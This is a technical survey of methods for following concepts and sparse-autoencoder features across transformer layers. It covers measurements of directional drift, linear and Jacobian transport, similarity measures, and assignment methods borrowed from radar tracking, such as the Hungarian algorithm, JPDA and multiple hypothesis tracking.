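Concept directions turn a lot over many layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed contrast directions for 17 concepts in 29 models and divided each network into segments around the layers where the concept was easiest to separate. The cosine between the directions at a segment's first and last layers averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs. Estimation error alone would give a cosine of about 0.970. From a segment's last layer to the next layer, the cosine averaged 0.828, excluding segments that end at the network's final layer.

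Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, followed 201 mathematical concepts, such as "group" and "metric space", through four models. A concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88–0.90. If a direction turns by that much at each layer, and the turns are unrelated, the cosine falls to about $0.89^{10} \approx 0.31$ after ten steps. This is close to Henry's average for a whole segment, so steady turning could explain most of the drop across a segment, although the models and concepts differ.

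Gangloff also built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random, and their vectors drifted at the same rate. The drift is therefore mostly a property of the residual stream. A smooth track is also poor evidence of a concept, because vectors computed from random texts produce equally smooth tracks.

Much of the drift is common to all concepts. Gangloff fitted one orthogonal map, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection, between two layers using 75% of the concepts. The map predicted the vectors of the remaining 25% better than assuming no change:

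| Distance between layers | Cosine, assuming no change | Cosine, using the shared map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

When a ship turns, every echo on its radar shifts at once, so engineers correct for the ship's own turn before looking for the movement of other vessels. A similar correction for the shift that features share between layers would help a feature tracker most when a track has to cross layers with no detection. If a direction's similarity to its starting point falls by a factor of 0.89 per layer without the correction, it just passes a 0.7 gate after three layers and fails after four. When the correction was applied, the average similarity in all four models was still above the gate at a distance of four layers.

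The figures may make the map look better than it is, because Gangloff computed the vectors from the same texts at every layer, and any accident of the sample carries over from layer to layer. The map also applies only to the space that the concept vectors span, which is a small part of the stream. Vectors computed from two halves of the texts agreed only moderately, with a reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers.

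Some directions turn more slowly than others. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that steering directions, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior, rotate with depth but keep the same relations to one another at each layer. One direction, built from a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of 0.4–0.5 over 14–16 layers, whereas a cosine of 0.89 per layer would compound to about 0.17. Directions may also turn faster at some depths than at others. In Gangloff's models, the cosines between layers formed three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth. $Q$ should probably be larger at such boundaries and smaller for features that have proved steady.

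These results do not show that one feature is turning. Henry uses the same sentence pairs to compute a direction separately at each layer, and stresses that the "rotation" is a difference between these independent readings. The readings would look much the same if one feature faded while another that separates the same sentences took over. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry compares directions for the same concept at a shallow and a deep peak of separation. Their cosines average 0.12–0.41, depending on the concept, and the data do not show whether they are two features or one that turned between the peaks. A tracker must assign one track or two, so it needs evidence other than direction.

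### Transport by the layer itself

A more ambitious forecast uses the layer's own computation. One way is to fit a linear map from the activations at one layer to those at a later one, as Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, did for one model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\ell+k} = T\mathbf{x}_\ell + \mathbf{b}$$

Fitting $T$ needs only pairs of activations on the same token, so the tracker doesn't have to match any latents first. Szablewski and Masiak took the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ of a latent at the later layer and checked how well $\mathbf{d}^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\ell+k}$ predicted $\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{x}_{\ell+k}$. For many latents at layer 10, maps from one and four layers earlier explained more than 95% of the variance. Prediction generally got worse over longer distances and in later layers. At layer 21, however, it was worst from ten layers back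 and improved from further away. Szablewski and Masiak don't explain why.

A linear map can predict a latent accurately even when no single earlier feature continues as that latent. For example, it can perfectly predict a layer-10 latent that is the sum of two layer-9 features. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such combinations from features that a layer passes on unchanged. A failed prediction is more informative because it suggests that the layers in between computed the latent nonlinearly or that the information came from another token.

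The other way is to compute the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $J_\ell = \partial\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1}/\partial\mathbf{x}_\ell$. A small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ becomes approximately $J_\ell\boldsymbol{\delta}$ one layer later, so the forecast for a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ is $J_\ell\mathbf{d}$, scaled to length one. The residual connection contributes the identity matrix to the Jacobian, and the attention block and MLP contribute the rest.

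*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians on 1,000 text samples for three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the blocks' contribution relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones, so persistence is a worse approximation near the input. Early layers also behave much like rotations. The overlap between the directions that a layer amplifies most and the directions in which it writes the result was only 0.04 at layer 2, where chance gives 0.016, and 0.70 at layer 29. These measures give most weight to the few directions that a layer amplifies strongly, so an ordinary feature may persist better than they suggest.

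Forecasts become unreliable when they pass through many layers' Jacobians in a row. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama and found an effective rank of about 7 out of 4,096, meaning that nearly all the amplification is in a handful of directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after, so training increases this concentration. The concentration makes forecasts for unrelated features look alike. For example, suppose two perpendicular directions each have a component of 0.1 along some third direction. If the layers amplify the third direction a hundredfold and leave the rest unchanged, the two forecasts have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A tracker should therefore forecast over only one or a few layers at a time, then start again from the latest detection.

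The Jacobian $J$ pushes a direction that writes to the stream, such as a decoder direction, forward to a later layer. Its transpose pulls a direction $\mathbf{u}$ that reads from the stream at a later layer, such as an encoder direction, back to an earlier one as $J^\top\mathbf{u}$. The Jacobian lens, described in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), averages the Jacobian over many texts and pulls the output direction for each vocabulary token back to an earlier layer. *J-CoT* (2026) uses similar Jacobians to build a dictionary for each layer. The dictionaries share one index, so entries with the same number correspond by construction.

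Anchoring a track to a word would settle its identity without any matching, but the track might follow the wrong object. Gangloff compared vectors for mathematical concepts with the directions that most raise the probability of each concept's name, and found cosines between −0.08 and 0.11. A track anchored to the word "refuse" could follow whatever makes the model likely to write that word and miss the representation of refusal.

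The measurements leave the filter's assumptions in the following state.

| Assumption | Between layers | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The motion model is linear and known | A shared linear map captures much of the movement, but the exact Jacobian differs from token to token | Fit one map for each pair of layers |
| Different objects move independently | Much of the drift is common to all concepts | Remove the common drift first |
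| Errors are independent from frame to frame | Contrast vectors use the same texts at every layer, and SAEs may share starting weights | Use fresh texts and different seeds |
| Errors are Gaussian with known covariance | The covariance is too large to estimate, and latents differ in reliability | Set the gate from trusted pairs |
| The state can be any vector | Directions have length one, so averages leave the allowed set | Rescale after each update |

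There is little reason to assume constant velocity across layers, though radar trackers often do. Henry's "angular velocity" measures how far a direction turned but not which way. Fernando and Guitchounts found about chance-level overlap between the directions in which one layer writes most strongly and those that the next layer amplifies most.

### Three kinds of similarity

The gate so far compares decoder directions only. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three similarities between a latent $j$ in one SAE and a latent $k$ in another. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions, $\mathbf{d}_j^\top\mathbf{d}_k$. Activation similarity, or co-activation, compares the strengths $h_j$ and $h_k$ with which the latents are active on the same inputs:

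$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_t h_j(t)\,h_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(t)^2}}$$

where the sums run over the tokens $t$ in a large sample of text.

Causal similarity compares effects. Let $G$ be the rest of the network, from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ to the output. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$\mathbf{e}_j = G(\mathbf{x} - h_j\mathbf{d}_j) - G(\mathbf{x})$$

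and causal similarity is the average inner product of $\mathbf{e}_j$ and $\mathbf{e}_k$, normalized in the same way as co-activation.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and the reverse. For example, if one latent is active on refusals in English and another on refusals in French, and both write the same direction, their decoder similarity is 1 but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together. If two properties always occur together in equal strength, and the model represents them in perpendicular directions, the latents for the two properties have an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder similarity of 0.

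Causal similarity combines the two under certain conditions. If removing a latent is a small change and the Jacobian $J$ from the activation to the output is the same for every input, then

$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) \cdot \cos(J\mathbf{d}_j, J\mathbf{d}_k)$$

The effects of two latents can therefore agree only to the extent that the latents are active together. Their effects can agree even if their decoder directions are perpendicular, because the rest of the network may turn both into the same change in the output. When the Jacobian varies with the input, as it does in real models, a similar limit holds if co-activation is weighted toward inputs where the latents have larger effects.

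Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs at one location in a model. The same algebra extends to two layers if the Jacobians are constant. Let $A$ be the Jacobian of the step from layer 12 to layer 13, and $J_{13}$ the Jacobian from layer 13 to the output. For a latent $j$ at layer 12 and a latent $k$ at layer 13,

$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) \cdot \cos(J_{13}A\mathbf{d}_j,\; J_{13}\mathbf{d}_k)$$

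Causal similarity includes a motion model because its formula applies $A$ to $\mathbf{d}_j$ before comparing the result with $\mathbf{d}_k$. Decoder similarity between layers implicitly assumes that $A$ leaves $\mathbf{d}_j$ unchanged. Activation similarity needs no motion model because it compares lists of tokens, and the tokens are the same at every layer.

Each measure can give false positives. Two unrelated latents that are each active at constant strength on half of all tokens have an activation similarity of 0.5 by chance, compared with only 0.005 if each is active on 0.5% of tokens. Causal similarity may be high for different features that are active together if the later layers map both to the same few output directions. It also takes the most compute, because calculating it exactly requires rerunning the remaining layers for each latent removed. A tracker could use decoder and activation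 similarity to find candidates, and use causal similarity only for the doubtful ones.

### Matching latents by the contexts in which they are active

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent by the contexts in which it is most active and compares those contexts in one layer's space, which avoids comparing directions from different layers. The method uses this comparison to find, for example, the counterpart at layer 12 of a latent at layer 13.

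1. For each latent, find the 500 tokens on which it is most active, and give each token a weight proportional to the activation, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Place every token at its residual or MLP vector at layer 13, including the tokens chosen by the layer-12 latents. Each latent is now a weighted cloud of points in the same space.
3. Keep the 25 layer-12 latents whose clouds have the nearest centers.
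4. Compute the Wasserstein distance from the layer-13 latent to each of the 25, and choose the nearest.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move the weight of one cloud so that it becomes the other, where moving weight farther takes more work. Two latents can be close without sharing any tokens, as long as their tokens have similar vectors. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant leaves its cloud unchanged, so differences in scale between layers don't affect the distance.

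Cao and colleagues prove when a finite sample of text gives the right choice. Let $\Delta$ be the margin by which the best candidate beats the second best with unlimited data, and suppose that sampling changes every distance by at most $\varepsilon$. The choice is certain to be correct if

$$\Delta > 2\varepsilon$$

In the worst case, the best candidate's distance rises by $\varepsilon$ and a rival's falls by $\varepsilon$, which narrows the margin between them by $2\varepsilon$. If the distances are 1.0 and 1.3, for example, errors below 0.15 cannot change the order. A tracker could use the margin to flag doubtful links. But the theorem assumes the nearest candidate is correct. There is always a nearest candidate, even if the feature has no counterpart at the other layer, so the method still needs a gate.

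Cao and colleagues tested the method on 100 latents in each of six settings. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, captioned each latent based on the text that activated it most, then used the captions to judge whether the two matched latents were similar. The table gives the percentage judged similar. "Decoder cosine" is the measure that Laptev and colleagues used for their flow graphs. SAE Match is an earlier method that rescales the decoder directions before comparing them. Attribution picks the earlier latent that contributes most to the later one.

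| Layers | Cao and colleagues | Decoder cosine | SAE Match | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

The large advantage on Gemma probably has much to do with where the SAEs are placed. The Gemma SAEs read the output of each layer's MLP, which is added to the residual stream. One MLP's output does not persist as part of the next MLP's output, so there is little reason for the decoder directions to agree. The GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream itself, where decoder cosine does almost as well at adjacent layers. The two cases also differ in model and type of SAE, so comparing them doesn't isolate the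 cause, but the Gemma result of 58.6% against 20.4% should not count against decoder cosine in the residual stream.

Small differences in the table mean little. The published intervals, about two points either way, include only the variation between repeated runs of the judge. With 100 latents, a score of 58.6% has a standard error of nearly 5 points from sampling alone. When Cao and colleagues reran GPT-2 layers 5 and 6 with the same settings, their method scored 72.2% instead of 68.2%, a change larger than the gap between their method and decoder cosine.

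The judge may also be biased toward the method, because it is given only the text on which the latents are most active, the same evidence the method uses to choose matches. Cao and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on captions, in which they replaced each latent with its match and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The results barely differed between methods. For Gemma's adjacent layers, the loss was 2.74784 with their matches and 2.74774 with those from decoder cosine.

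Human judges gave some independent support. Cao and colleagues took latents from layer 19 of Gemma that are active on sums such as "3 + 5 =", and plotted each latent's activation for all 100 pairs of digits. A latent for "the first number is 5" appears as a single row. Ten volunteers ranked the matches without knowing which method had produced them, and placed those of Cao and colleagues substantially higher. But all these latents came from one layer, so the test provides no evidence about movement between layers.

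The full Wasserstein distance may matter less than the shared space. Cao and colleagues tried reducing each cloud to its center. This was slightly worse at adjacent layers, with 55.2% on Gemma, but better from layer 12 to layer 25, with 39.6% against 33.6% for the full distance. The method also needs few tokens. With 16 tokens per latent instead of 500, the scores at adjacent layers were 71.6% for GPT-2 and 61.0% for Gemma. A tracker could start with centers computed from a few dozen tokens and use the full distance only when the best candidates are nearly tied.

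The same distance can group latents from many layers at once. Researchers often explain a model's answer with a circuit, a graph of the latents that contributed to it, and merge similar latents by hand into "supernodes". Cao and colleagues automate this by joining each token's vectors from all layers end to end, using the result as the token's position, and then clustering the latents. To score a supernode, they had another language model caption half of its latents and try to tell the other half from latents outside the supernode. Guessing would be right about half the time. On circuits of 200 latents, the method scored 0.64 for Gemma and 0.74 for GPT-2, compared with 0.55 and 0.72 for decoder cosine. Like a track, a supernode collects related latents from several layers, but it may contain several latents from one layer and doesn't specify which of them leads to which.

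### Errors from chaining matches

A tracker can match features in layer 5 directly to features in layer 11, or match each layer to the next and compose the six steps. Direct matching is harder because the representation changes more between the two layers. Each step in the chain is easier, but any of them can go wrong, and every intermediate layer adds a dictionary that may lack the feature.

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Cao and colleagues scored the two decoder-based methods both directly and as chains, so their results can test this formula. The prediction below takes $p$ to be each method's score on the one pair of adjacent layers that they tested in that model.

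| Layers and method | Steps | Predicted for chain | Measured for chain | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 to 11, decoder cosine | 6 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-2, 5 to 11, SAE Match | 6 | 3.0% | 6.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11, decoder cosine | 11 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11, SAE Match | 11 | 0.2% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemma, 12 to 25, decoder cosine | 13 | about 0 | 9.4% | 10.0% |
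| Gemma, 12 to 25, SAE Match | 13 | about 0 | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma, 0 to 25, decoder cosine | 25 | about 0 | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| Gemma, 0 to 25, SAE Match | 25 | about 0 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

The formula fits the first row well, since $0.662^6 = 0.084$, but the other rows fit badly. For Gemma from layer 12 to layer 25, it predicts about one success in a billion for decoder cosine, but the judge accepted 9.4%.

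There are several possible reasons. Successes at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because a feature that is easy to match at one step is probably easy to match at the next. The success rate may also differ from layer to layer, and Cao and colleagues measured only one adjacent pair in each model. Finally, the judge may rate a few percent of unrelated latents as similar. All eight chains scored between 4% and 11% regardless of length, as we would expect if most of them had broken and the judge was accepting some pairs by chance. Scoring random pairs would measure that chance rate, but the published table has no such baseline. If the rate is near 5%, the agreement in the first row is partly luck. That agreement is weak evidence in any case, because it rests on about eight latents (7.8% of 100).

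Chaining scored lower than direct matching in all four comparisons on GPT-2, and by a wide margin from layer 5 to layer 11. Results on Gemma were mixed. From layer 12 to layer 25, chaining barely changed the score for decoder cosine and raised it for SAE Match. Direct matching was already so inaccurate there that chaining could not lower the accuracy much.

A tracker can compare a latent at layer 11 with the track's detections at layers 10, 9 and 8, correcting each comparison for the shared drift, so that one bad latent at layer 10 doesn't determine the rest of the track. If the direct link from layer 8 and the chain through layers 9 and 10 lead to different latents at layer 11, at least one link is wrong, and the tracker can lower its confidence in that part of the track.

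## Assigning features to tracks when several candidates fit

Two tracks can compete for the same latent. Suppose tracks A and B have both reached layer 12, and layer 13 has two latents that might continue them. The table gives the similarity between each track and each candidate.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Track B | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Both tracks have their highest score with candidate 1. Most trackers allow a detection to belong to only one track, so one of the two tracks must take a different candidate. Features that split or merge break this rule. The standard association methods give different answers even in this small case.

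### Nearest neighbor

The simplest method takes a track's forecast and the detections inside its gate, and gives the track the closest one. Li and Bar-Shalom (1996), in *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters*, worked out how often this choice is right. They assume that the real detection has a Gaussian error and that false detections fall evenly over the gate. For positions in two dimensions,

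$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{P_D}{2\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha\gamma}\right), \qquad \alpha = \beta + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $P_D$ is the detection probability, $\gamma$ sets the gate, and $\beta$ is the average number of false detections within one expected gap of the forecast. Li and Bar-Shalom give a typical case in which $P_D$ is 0.7, $\beta$ is 0.3 and the gate admits 99% of real detections. The formula then gives 44%. The filter picks a false detection 54% of the time and finds nothing 2% of the time. Without clutter it would be right 69% of the time. The filter also treats its choice as certain, so its estimated error shrinks as much after a wrong choice as after a right one.

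The percentages do not apply to latents, because random directions almost never pass a gate at a cosine of 0.7. Most competitors inside the gate are other latents with related directions, which are harder to tell from the correct match than scattered noise is.

In the example, nearest neighbor assigns candidate 1 to both tracks and candidate 2 to neither, so A and B seem to merge. If the method runs backward and matches each candidate to its best predecessor, both candidates go to A, so A seems to split and B seems to end. The scores are the same in both cases, so the apparent merge or split comes from the direction of matching. The flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues use the backward version.

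A common fix is to match the highest-scoring pair first, remove both members, and repeat. This greedy method matches A with candidate 1 at 0.80 and leaves B with candidate 2 at 0.30, for a total of 1.10. With a gate of 0.7, B would have no match at layer 13, and candidate 2 would start a new track.

### Graphs built from activations

An early study of how latents relate across layers used nearest-neighbor links with a threshold. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents at adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using SAEs with 24,576 latents each. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and computed four similarities for every pair:

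- Pearson correlation between the two latents' activations.
- Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency, the share of the earlier latent's active tokens on which the later one is also active.
- Necessity, the share of the later latent's active tokens on which the earlier one is also active.

A feature counted as passed through if a latent in the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. A feature for the word "panic" passed from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and up to 80% did in the later layers.

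These shares depend heavily on the threshold. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 by judging whether pairs of automatic descriptions meant the same thing. A feature that the next SAE failed to learn would also count as having disappeared. To test for this, they took latents with no close successor and looked for their directions in the next SAE's reconstruction error. They found no sign of those directions, which suggests that the next SAE had not left the features out. It may have represented them with several other latents, or the directions may have turned.

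This method allows a latent to have several partners, and some of the most informative links depend on this. A layer-2 latent for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer-1 latents are also active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names. A one-to-one method would have to drop one of these links. A layer-2 latent for "evidence" in many contexts links to a layer-4 latent for court evidence.

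Balcells and colleagues also removed earlier latents and measured the change in later ones. Pairs with higher similarity showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. Removing one latent can have little effect if a second one is enough to activate the later latent. They also tried decoder cosine similarity, but dropped it after unpromising early results.

### Optimal one-to-one assignment

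Greedy matching fails in the example because it gains 0.02 for A and loses 0.49 for B. Optimal assignment compares whole sets of pairings instead. Emami, Pardalos and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Methods for Solving Assignment Problems in Multi-Target Tracking*, write the problem as

$$\min_x \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of giving detection $j$ to track $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the tracker makes that pairing and 0 otherwise. Each row and each column of $x$ must sum to 1. The Hungarian algorithm, which Kuhn and Munkres developed in the 1950s, finds the best answer without trying every combination. With 1 minus the similarity as the cost, it handles the example as follows.

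1. List the costs. Track A has 0.20 and 0.22, and track B has 0.21 and 0.70.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row. A now has 0 and 0.02, and B has 0 and 0.49. Every complete assignment uses one entry from each row, so this cannot change which one is best.
3. Subtract the smallest cost in each column. The entries for candidate 2 become 0 for A and 0.47 for B.
4. Choose zeros that share no row or column. The only such choice gives candidate 2 to A and candidate 1 to B.

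The total similarity is 1.57, compared with 1.10 for the greedy method. Larger problems often need more rounds of subtraction before there are enough zeros.

As written, the constraints require every track to be matched to a detection. Trackers relax this by adding dummy entries, with their own penalties, for false alarms and missed detections. Without these entries, the tracker could match a latent that has no real counterpart to another latent's correct partner.

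Even with dummy entries, the Hungarian algorithm returns only a list of pairs, without showing how close the rival assignment was. If B's second score rose from 0.30 to 0.75, the rival assignment would total 1.55 instead of 1.10. The algorithm would still return the same pairs, which total 1.57, although the two assignments would be nearly tied.

Near-ties are hard to avoid in a large dictionary. To analyze when two SAE training runs should produce matching features, Ghosh and colleagues had to assume that the best matching beats every other one by a fixed margin. That margin can be no larger than the smallest loss in match quality from swapping the matches of any two of the thousands of latents. The best overall assignment may therefore be almost arbitrary for some latents and clear for most others.

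### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, applied optimal assignment to SAEs at different layers. Their method, SAE Match, starts from the idea that two layers hold similar features in a different order. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings the weights closest together. For the decoder directions, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \sum_j \left\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{(\ell)} - \mathbf{d}_{\pi(j)}^{(\ell+1)} \right\rVert^2$$

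Reordering the features doesn't change the sum of the directions' squared lengths, so minimizing the total squared distance between matched directions is the same as maximizing their total inner product. This is a linear assignment problem, and it needs only the SAEs' weights, with no text or activations.

The method also uses the thresholds $\theta_j$ above which Gemma Scope latents become active. These thresholds tend to grow with depth, like the length of the residual stream. SAE Match "folds" each threshold into the latent's encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_j$, bias $b_j$ and decoder direction:

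$$\mathbf{e}_j' = \frac{\mathbf{e}_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad b_j' = \frac{b_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_j' = \theta_j\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad \theta_j' = 1$$

The SAE's output stays the same. For example, a latent with threshold 4 and activation 8 becomes one with threshold 1, activation 2 and a decoder direction four times as long.

After folding, the decoder score for latents $j$ and $k$ is $\theta_j\theta_k\cos(\mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{d}_k)$, so latents with high thresholds have more influence on the assignment. Doubling every threshold at one layer would double every score and leave the best assignment unchanged, so uniform growth of the residual stream cannot affect the assignment through the decoder scores alone. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the benefit of folding to the stream's growth, but any benefit must come from differences between latents at the same layer or, since the full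 method matches both encoder and decoder weights, from a new balance between the two.

#### Experiments on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues matched residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer in Gemma 2 2B. To judge the matches, they had GPT-4o mini compare the automatic descriptions of paired latents and label each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 judgments on 100 paths across 16 layers. Matching on decoder weights alone worked about as well as using all the weights, but matching on encoder weights alone did poorly.

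Folding improved the labels. It also lowered the matching error, but this is not separate evidence for folding. Balagansky and colleagues measured the error on folded weights, and folded matching minimizes that error, so it was bound to do better. Pairing latents by number gave a high error, so the shared random seed in Gemma Scope did not keep the numbering aligned from layer to layer, though it may still have made matching easier.

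Feature pairs with low error more often had the same meaning. When matching started at layer 10, 12 or 20, the similarity between matched features' descriptions declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

Before about layer 10, hardly any pairs were labeled "same". Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity between the SAEs. The average number of active latents per token is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. If one SAE uses twice as many latents to describe an activation as the next layer's SAE, a one-to-one match cannot fit well. When they chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active latents, the matched latents explained clearly more of the variance in the next layer's activations.

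Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because the counts stay between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, while the "same" labels remain near zero until about layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may each have several meanings, which would make their descriptions unreliable. This is supported by the fact that matched latents in the early layers still tended somewhat to be active together. The Jacobian measurements also indicated that early layers transform the stream more, so comparing directions without correcting for movement may work badly there. Repeating the matching after fitting a shared map between each pair of layers would test this.

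#### The layer-skipping test

If the matches are right, a model should be able to use them to skip a layer. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the activation at one layer, reordered the latents to follow the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onward, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

The result is weaker evidence that the matches are correct than it seems, because reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching did at least as well, and did better in the early layers. In a separate test at layers 20 and 21, matching worsened predictions more than reusing the reconstruction did. Late layers can therefore change the stream so little that skipping one is fairly safe, whether or not the latents are matched correctly.

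The test at layers 20 and 21 also varied the SAEs' sparsity. Matched latents explained the most variance when about 70 latents were active per token. With fewer, the SAEs described the activation poorly, and with more than 100, there were more latents to match and bad pairs added more noise. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one counterpart.

### Joint probabilistic data association

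*Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1975) describes a filter that tracks a single object. The filter computes the probability that each detection in the gate came from that object, then updates the track with an average weighted by those probabilities instead of choosing one detection.

In the example, we can give each pairing a weight of $\exp(\text{score}/0.1)$ and scale the weights to add up to 1. If we use the original scores and treat each track separately, candidate 1 belongs to A with probability 0.55 and to B with probability 0.99. These probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible if only one track can have the candidate.

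Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) removes this contradiction. Using the same table of scores, the tracker lists every way of assigning all the tracks at once and computes the probability of each (Stone Soup, *Joint probabilistic data association tutorial*). The probability that A takes candidate 1 is the sum of the probabilities of the joint assignments in which it does. *Sonar Tracking of Multiple Targets Using Joint Probabilistic Data Association* (Fortmann, Bar-Shalom and Scheffe, 1983) introduced JPDA for passive sonar, where the chance of detecting a target at any moment is low, and reported a dramatic improvement in a simulation with two strongly interfering targets.

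If both tracks continue, the example has only two joint assignments:

| B's score with candidate 2 | Total for A–1, B–2 | Total for A–2, B–1 | Probability of A–2, B–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probability that A takes candidate 1 falls from 0.55 to 0.01, because candidate 1 is the only good match for B. In the second row, JPDA favors the same pairs as the Hungarian algorithm, but with probabilities close to 0.5, so a researcher could mark both tracks as doubtful from layer 13 onward.

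These probabilities depend on which assignments the tracker allows. If a track can also go unmatched, with a score of 0.5, there are seven joint assignments, and the probability of the best one falls from 0.99 to 0.84 in the first row and from 0.55 to 0.49 in the second.

The divisor matters just as much, since changing it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the 0.55 to 0.88. In radar, the scores are log-likelihoods, so the sensor model fixes this scale. Similarities between latents have no natural scale, so a researcher would have to fit the divisor to cases with a known answer, such as artificial data with known features.

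JPDA's best-known failure is that its averaging tends to make neighboring tracks run together. *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence* (Blom and Bloem, 2000) describes this problem. In the second row, A would move to a mixture of 55% candidate 2 and 45% candidate 1, and B to the reverse. If the two candidates have a cosine of 0.5, the two mixtures have a cosine of 0.99, and the tracker can hardly tell the tracks apart at the next layer. A tracker for latents could avoid this by reporting the probabilities but keeping an actual latent, rather than an average, as each track's position.

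The number of joint assignments grows quickly. If any of ten tracks can match any of ten candidates, and any track or candidate can go unmatched, there are about 234 million. *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models* (Wei, Liang and Meyer, 2025) uses belief propagation to approximate the assignment probabilities, passing messages between tracks and candidates instead of listing every combination.

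### Multiple hypothesis tracking

JPDA averages the candidates in each frame before moving to the next, so later frames cannot reverse a bad average. Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT), which Donald Reid published in 1979, keeps the competing assignments separate. In the interview *The Birth of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong and Reid, 2024), Reid describes the idea as delaying association decisions until more data arrive.

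In the example with B's second score at 0.75, an MHT tracker holds two hypotheses after layer 13, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If candidate 1 clearly continues as latent 3 at layer 14, and candidate 2 as latent 4, both hypotheses contain those two links, so the links' scores cannot decide between them. The tracker can instead decide by comparing the layer-14 latents directly with the two tracks at layer 12.

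| Hypothesis | Total at layer 13 | Direct comparison of layers 12 and 14 | New total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–2–4, B–1–3 | 1.57 | 0.60 + 0.58 | 2.75 | 0.10 |
| A–1–3, B–2–4 | 1.55 | 0.72 + 0.70 | 2.97 | 0.90 |

The hypothesis that was slightly behind is now well ahead. A tracker that ran the Hungarian algorithm at layer 13 would already have committed to the other hypothesis. The 0.90 is somewhat too high, because the direct comparison partly repeats evidence from the earlier scores.

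The weakness of MHT is the number of hypotheses. If one pair of tracks faces two options at each of 25 steps, there are already more than 33 million. Trackers control this in several ways:

- They delete hypotheses whose probability falls below a limit such as 0.001.
- They combine hypotheses that lead to similar estimates.
- They force a final decision about each frame after a fixed number of later frames.
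- They keep only the $k$ best hypotheses.

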